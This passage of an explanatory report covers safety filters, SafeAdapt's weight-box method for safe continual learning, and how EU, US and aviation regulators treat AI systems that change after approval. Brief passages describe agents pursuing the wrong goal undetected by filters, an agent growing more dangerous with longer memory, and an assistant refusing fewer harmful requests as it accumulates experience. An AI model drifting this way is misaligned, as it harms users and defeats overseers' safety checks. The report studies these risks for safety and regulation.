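The filter also affected performance. It began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed between the pilot and the filter. A sharper rule could reduce the bobbing but would leave the pilot with less control. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the school tested improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, but gives no measurements from these tests.

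### Keeping every update inside a safe region

A filter can hide a policy's faults by correcting its actions. If an update destroys what the policy had learned about safety (catastrophic forgetting), observers may not notice until the filter fails. They could watch for this by recording how often the filter intervenes. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) proposes a way to prevent the forgetting itself.

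Their method, SafeAdapt, starts with a policy that is safe on an old task and lets it learn a new one:

1. Engineers supply a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. In the game Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice, stepping into a hole is unsafe.
2. A program lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there.
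3. It calculates how far each weight of the network can move up or down while the policy still chooses a safe action in every listed state. These ranges form a box around the original weights, and the program makes the box as large as it can.
4. The policy learns the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning. After each update, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of it. This step is called *projection*.

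A network with two weights shows why this works. Suppose that in one state, a safe action scores w₁ = 2, an unsafe one scores w₂ = 0.5, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. If each weight may move by at most 0.7, the safe score is at least 1.3 and the unsafe score at most 1.2, so every policy in the box acts safely. An update for the new task might change the weights to 1.0 and 1.4, which would make the agent choose the unsafe action. Projecting these weights back onto the box gives 1.3 and 1.2, so the agent still chooses the safe action.

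A real network has many layers, so the program passes the ranges of the weights through them one by one to find the worst possible output. It then checks the total probability p that the policy gives to the n safe actions in a state. If an unsafe action were the most likely one, its probability would be at least p/n. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p + p/n ≤ 1 and p would be at most n/(n + 1). A higher p therefore proves that the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions, p must exceed 75%.

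Both steps are conservative. A policy with p = 70% may be safe and still fail the test, and the calculated ranges become looser with each layer, which makes the box smaller than it needs to be. Safe policies can also lie outside the box. In the small example, the weights 5 and 3 are safe, but the agent can never reach them.

### Results on ice and among apples

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one Frozen Lake layout of 4 × 4 squares, then on another with the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with EWC, a method that only penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The table gives averages over ten repetitions:

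| | Risky states with a safe choice, old lake | Safe episodes, old lake | Reward, old lake | Reward, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

EWC's agents chose safely in 94% of the risky states but completed only 60% of episodes without falling in, because one wrong choice is enough to fall in. A large enough reward on the new task can also outweigh a penalty, but it can't override projection. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the old task, but at 8 × 8 squares it did slightly worse than the other methods on the new task.

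In the other game, Poisoned Apple, agents had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. On the new task, SafeAdapt earned a reward of 0.96, the same as unrestricted training. On the old task, its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, also the same as with unrestricted training, so the certificate preserved safety on that task but not performance. Agents trained with every method avoided the poisoned apples in the old task's test episodes. SafeAdapt was safer only in states that the agents did not reach in those tests.

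The certificate also covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new lake's holes during or after learning. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains any policy that can do the new task well.

### What engineers must know in each case

Anisimov and colleagues say that SafeAdapt does not require full knowledge of how the environment behaves, which is true if someone can label the unsafe actions. This is easy on a frozen lake, where an unsafe action leads straight into a hole, but much harder for a car. If a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away, nothing it does in the next tenth of a second will cause a collision, so a rule that labels only collisions would mark every action as safe, even though a crash is already certain. To get a useful certificate, engineers would have to label every state from which the car can't stop in time as unsafe. That requires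 knowing the braking distance, and labels made for dry roads would be wrong in the rain.

| | Safety filter | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | A model of the machine, its limits and a working backup | Labels for all risky states, and a policy that is already safe |
| What may change | The whole policy | Each weight, within its range |
| Checking during use | At every step | None |
| Cost to performance | Early or rough interventions near the limits | Good policies outside the box are out of reach |
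| What invalidates the guarantee | The machine no longer matches the model | An action labelled safe becomes unsafe |

SafeAdapt's main advantage is that the agent runs without extra equipment that could fail. But its proof requires a finite list of states and actions, and an agent that always takes its most likely action. The simplified model of the X-62A in Guardrails describes the aircraft with eight numbers, and allowing 100 values for each would give ten million billion states. A filter is therefore more practical for an aircraft or a car at present, provided engineers know the machine well enough to build a reliable backup.

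Neither method makes an agent useful, since a car that never moves satisfies every filter and an agent that stands still on the ice never falls into a hole. To address this, Malaniya and colleagues built CALF-Wrapper, a program that combines a fixed learned policy with a slower fallback controller already proven to reach the goal and stay there. At each step, the program chooses between the two using the learned policy's own estimate of future reward and a random draw. They prove that the combination still reaches the goal under their assumptions.

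CALF-Wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of limits on the way to the goal, as Malaniya and colleagues state. A car under its control would eventually arrive but might hit something first. One could add a safety filter, but each time the filter changed an action, it might also undo the progress that the proof of arrival depends on, so someone would have to prove safety and arrival together.

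### Harms that are hard to write down

Both the filter and SafeAdapt protect only against harms that engineers can define in advance in terms of states and actions. Engineers can do this for altitude, load and distance. Guardrails had no rule about other aircraft in these tests, and Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work. Collision avoidance would fit the method well because sensors can measure the distance between two aircraft.

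The filter does not ensure that the agent intercepts the right aircraft. An agent that followed an airliner instead of the T-38 could stay within every limit on height, load and position. Like the CoinRun agent, it would be competently pursuing the wrong goal, and the filter would not intervene. To add a rule against this, engineers would need a reliable way to identify aircraft from sensor data, and a misidentification would make the filter fail, just as a wet road would.

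The problem is harder still for software assistants. Nobody can list every conversation in which a piece of medical advice would be dangerous, since the same sentence may help one patient and injure another. Some harms also build up from actions that are each harmless, such as small changes to a program that together create a security hole. A rule that checks single actions can catch these harms only if the state includes a record of earlier actions and someone has set a limit on their combined effect.

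## How regulators treat machines that change after approval

SafeAdapt lets a policy change only within a range that engineers have checked in advance. Some regulators now take a similar approach to product updates. They normally approve the version of a product that they examined, so an update can make the approval out of date, just as it can make an assistant's safety tests out of date. To avoid needing a new approval for every update, the manufacturer describes the changes it plans and how it will test them, and the regulator or assessor reviews this description along with the product.

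| Rules | Treatment of changes after approval | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Changes the manufacturer planned need no new assessment | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Changes fixed at the first assessment need no new one | High-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical device rules | Changes in an authorised plan need no new submission | In use since 2023 |
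| European aviation guidance | Covers only learning that ends before approval | New aviation rules must take the AI Act into account |

### Self-evolving behaviour in machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes aircraft, military machines and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it would not cover many of the experimental machines described so far.

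Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them cover machine learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function, whether sold separately as safety components or built into a machine. For example, if a camera system stops a robot arm when someone comes near, and keeps learning how to detect people, an independent body must assess it. This requirement does not apply when learning only affects how the arm picks up boxes and a conventional sensor stops the arm.

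The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about the term and favours a broad reading. The regulation's preamble excludes software that cannot learn or evolve, and a network with weights frozen before sale arguably fits that exclusion. But the preamble justifies the stricter treatment of self-evolving systems partly by their opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network is just as opaque. Manufacturers therefore can't be sure whether a frozen network in a safety function needs an independent assessment.

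Other rules on learning require the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could foreseeably arise when the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must prevent any change to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

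A machine needs a new assessment after the sale if it undergoes a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change is responsible for the assessment, so a factory that teaches its robot a dangerous new task could take on the manufacturer's duties.

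### Feedback loops and planned changes in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include software that selects job applicants, as well as AI safety components in certain products. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a *feedback loop*.

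Suppose a hiring program recommends applicants only if it estimates they have at least a 50% chance of doing the job well. It gives graduates of one college a 40% chance, although the true figure is 60%. The employer never hires them, so the program never receives results that would correct its estimate. An agent that starts by underestimating a good action has the same problem. The employer could correct the program's estimate by interviewing some low-rated applicants at random and recording how those it hires perform.

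Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. It also points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this definition must be. A provider could name the data, the schedule and the lowest acceptable accuracy, or it could write only "we will retrain the model on new data", which would give an inspector nothing to check.

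These provisions have had little practical effect so far because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

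Designs already on the market before these dates are generally exempt until they change significantly. This exemption spares manufacturers from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products.

The Omnibus also stops most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months before then, manufacturers will work under the Machinery Regulation without these additions. The Commission must carry over Article 15, so learning machines should face a rule on feedback loops. Article 43 is not among the provisions it must carry over, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition determines which changes require a new assessment.

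### A change plan for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most practical experience with planned changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission when changes are needed. In 2019, the FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan* as an alternative. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe the final guidance of August 2025. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan:

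- a description of the modifications the manufacturer may make
- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria that each must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn autonomously, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. *AEGIS* notes that manufacturers generally lock devices after authorisation, so patients encounter a series of fixed versions.

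Fibresolve, made by the company Imvaria, is one device with such a plan. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes software that analyses CT scans for signs of lung disease, as additional information for doctors. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, took it through an update:

1. The planned change added a second network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. The original network still handles patients for whom this information is missing.
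2. The developers trained the new network on patients who were not in the test group.
3. They ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs.
4. The new version had to detect more than 30% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. On both measures, it also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version.

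| | Old version | New version | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed. The updated device made three more detections and raised three fewer false alarms, but these differences could be due to chance. The test is therefore better evidence that the update did no serious harm than that it helped. The margin is also wide enough to allow a true fall in detection from 41% to 32%, which would mean missing more than a fifth of the patients the device used to detect.

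Imvaria staff took part in the study. Sources differ on when the FDA authorised the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that it was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA (2025) lists a decision date of 7 November 2025 for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)". The FDA confirms in its clearance letter that it reviewed and cleared a plan for the device.

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are still rare. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Dabek and colleagues, who did the count, looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the 43 devices.

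*Predetermined Change Control Plans* explains that the FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements. Without that information, a hospital knows that an update passed a test but not how demanding the test was.

### Why aviation separates training from flight

Aviation authorities have been more cautious. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its guidance on machine learning to *offline* learning, which ends before approval, and excluded *online* learning, in which the model changes during operation. Engineers document the training data, check that they cover the intended flight conditions, verify the trained model before and after installing it on the aircraft's computer, and then freeze it. The draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 or ED-324,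 was also limited to offline learning.

Manufacturers can still use flight data to train a new version, but they must show that the new version is acceptable before it flies. This rule prevents situations like that of the X-15, whose controller changed its gain in the air, so nobody could examine a new setting before the aircraft depended on it. One drawback is that an aircraft with unexpected damage might benefit from a controller that learns immediately.

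The European Commission must now take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. These requirements include the provision on feedback loops, but the duty to consider it does not itself permit an aircraft to learn in flight.

### Three designs under a change plan

A change plan combines a permitted range of changes with a test for each new version. SafeAdapt's box is a stricter form of this, because SafeAdapt proves that every policy in the box is safe on the old task. A written plan comes with no such proof, so its value depends on the test. A change plan suits Fibresolve because new versions are infrequent, developers can test each one before release, and two percentages summarize most of what matters about its performance.

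A frozen policy with memory, such as RAPTOR's network, adapts within a flight, but its weights never change. Adapting this way doesn't create a new version, so a plan that requires tests only for new versions would not require another test. A good first assessment would cover many sequences of events and limit how long the memory may run before a reset. Without such a limit, regulators could miss a failure like that of the Point agent, which became much more dangerous as its history grew.

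Suppose a robot arm uses the RL Token method to learn to plug in a customer's cables, practising for an hour on site. Its manufacturer could specify the permitted tasks, the part of the network that may change and a test after practice. But showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 attempts in a row without a failure. At a minute each, they would take about five hours, much longer than the practice.

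A test after practice also cannot protect people near the robot while it practises. The robot acts on each intermediate version of its policy as it learns, and the Machinery Regulation's rule against hazardous changes applies during learning too. A better plan would put fixed limits on force and movement in a separate controller that does not learn, as in runtime assurance. Engineers could verify the limits once and let the robot practise within them. This would also avoid the independent assessment required for safety functions that learn, as long as the learned policy performs no safety function. The five-hour test would then measure only how reliably the robot inserts plugs, and the customer could decide whether a shorter test is enough.

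*An assistant updated daily.* A plan could permit further training on user feedback and require each version to pass a fixed set of tests. If one update in ten were harmful and the tests caught 95% of those, the chance that at least one harmful update got through in 90 days would be 36%. The tests would also have to cover far more than the subject of the update, because training on insecure code can change how a model answers unrelated questions. Unlike updates to Fibresolve, these updates could not be judged by a pair of percentages.

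The task becomes harder still if each user's copy learns separately. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that there would be at least as many models as users, and that monitoring each one could invade users' privacy. Responsibility would also be unclear. In his example, an insurance agent's ordinary use of an assistant gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally, although its developer had taken effective precautions. The insurance agent may have no idea that the assistant has changed, whereas a factory generally knows when it has rebuilt a machine.

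### Do these rules prevent useful improvements?

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead European manufacturers to sell devices with static models. Such a model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. A proposed EU reform would introduce change plans for medical devices, but these would cover only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. A plan could therefore include retraining a model on newer scans, but not switching to a method invented later.

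The low number of US plans could support this criticism. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. But the count doesn't show how many manufacturers wanted a plan and could not get one. Some may expect few changes or prefer to make a new submission when they need one.

The criticism is most convincing for repairs and retraining that follow a familiar pattern, because delaying them harms patients and regulators learn little about the device from the delay. It is weaker for changes the manufacturer could not anticipate, because the original reviewers could not have assessed their risks. A new review is reasonable in those cases, though a regulator could make it faster.

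### Do they miss adaptation without new weights?

Rules based on versions can also overlook changes in an agent's memory. An assistant with frozen weights may refuse fewer harmful requests as it stores more experience, even though its version number stays the same. Manufacturers could move learning from the weights to the memory to avoid a new assessment.

It would help if the first approval covered the agent's behaviour, including after long use. The Machinery Regulation suits this approach because it refers to self-evolving "behaviour or logic" rather than to weights. Its requirement to stay within a defined task and movement space could therefore apply to a robot that adapts in context as well as one that retrains. But this depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define, and a manufacturer could argue that a network with frozen weights does not evolve.

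Regulators could remove the doubt by including memory in the description of the product. A plan would then state what the agent may store, how long it may keep it, and how much experience it may gain before someone must test it again. For a warehouse robot, that might mean clearing its memory every night and testing it over a full day's work. No test before release could last as long as an assistant that is useful because it remembers its user for years, so the developer would also have to test copies of its memory while people are using it.
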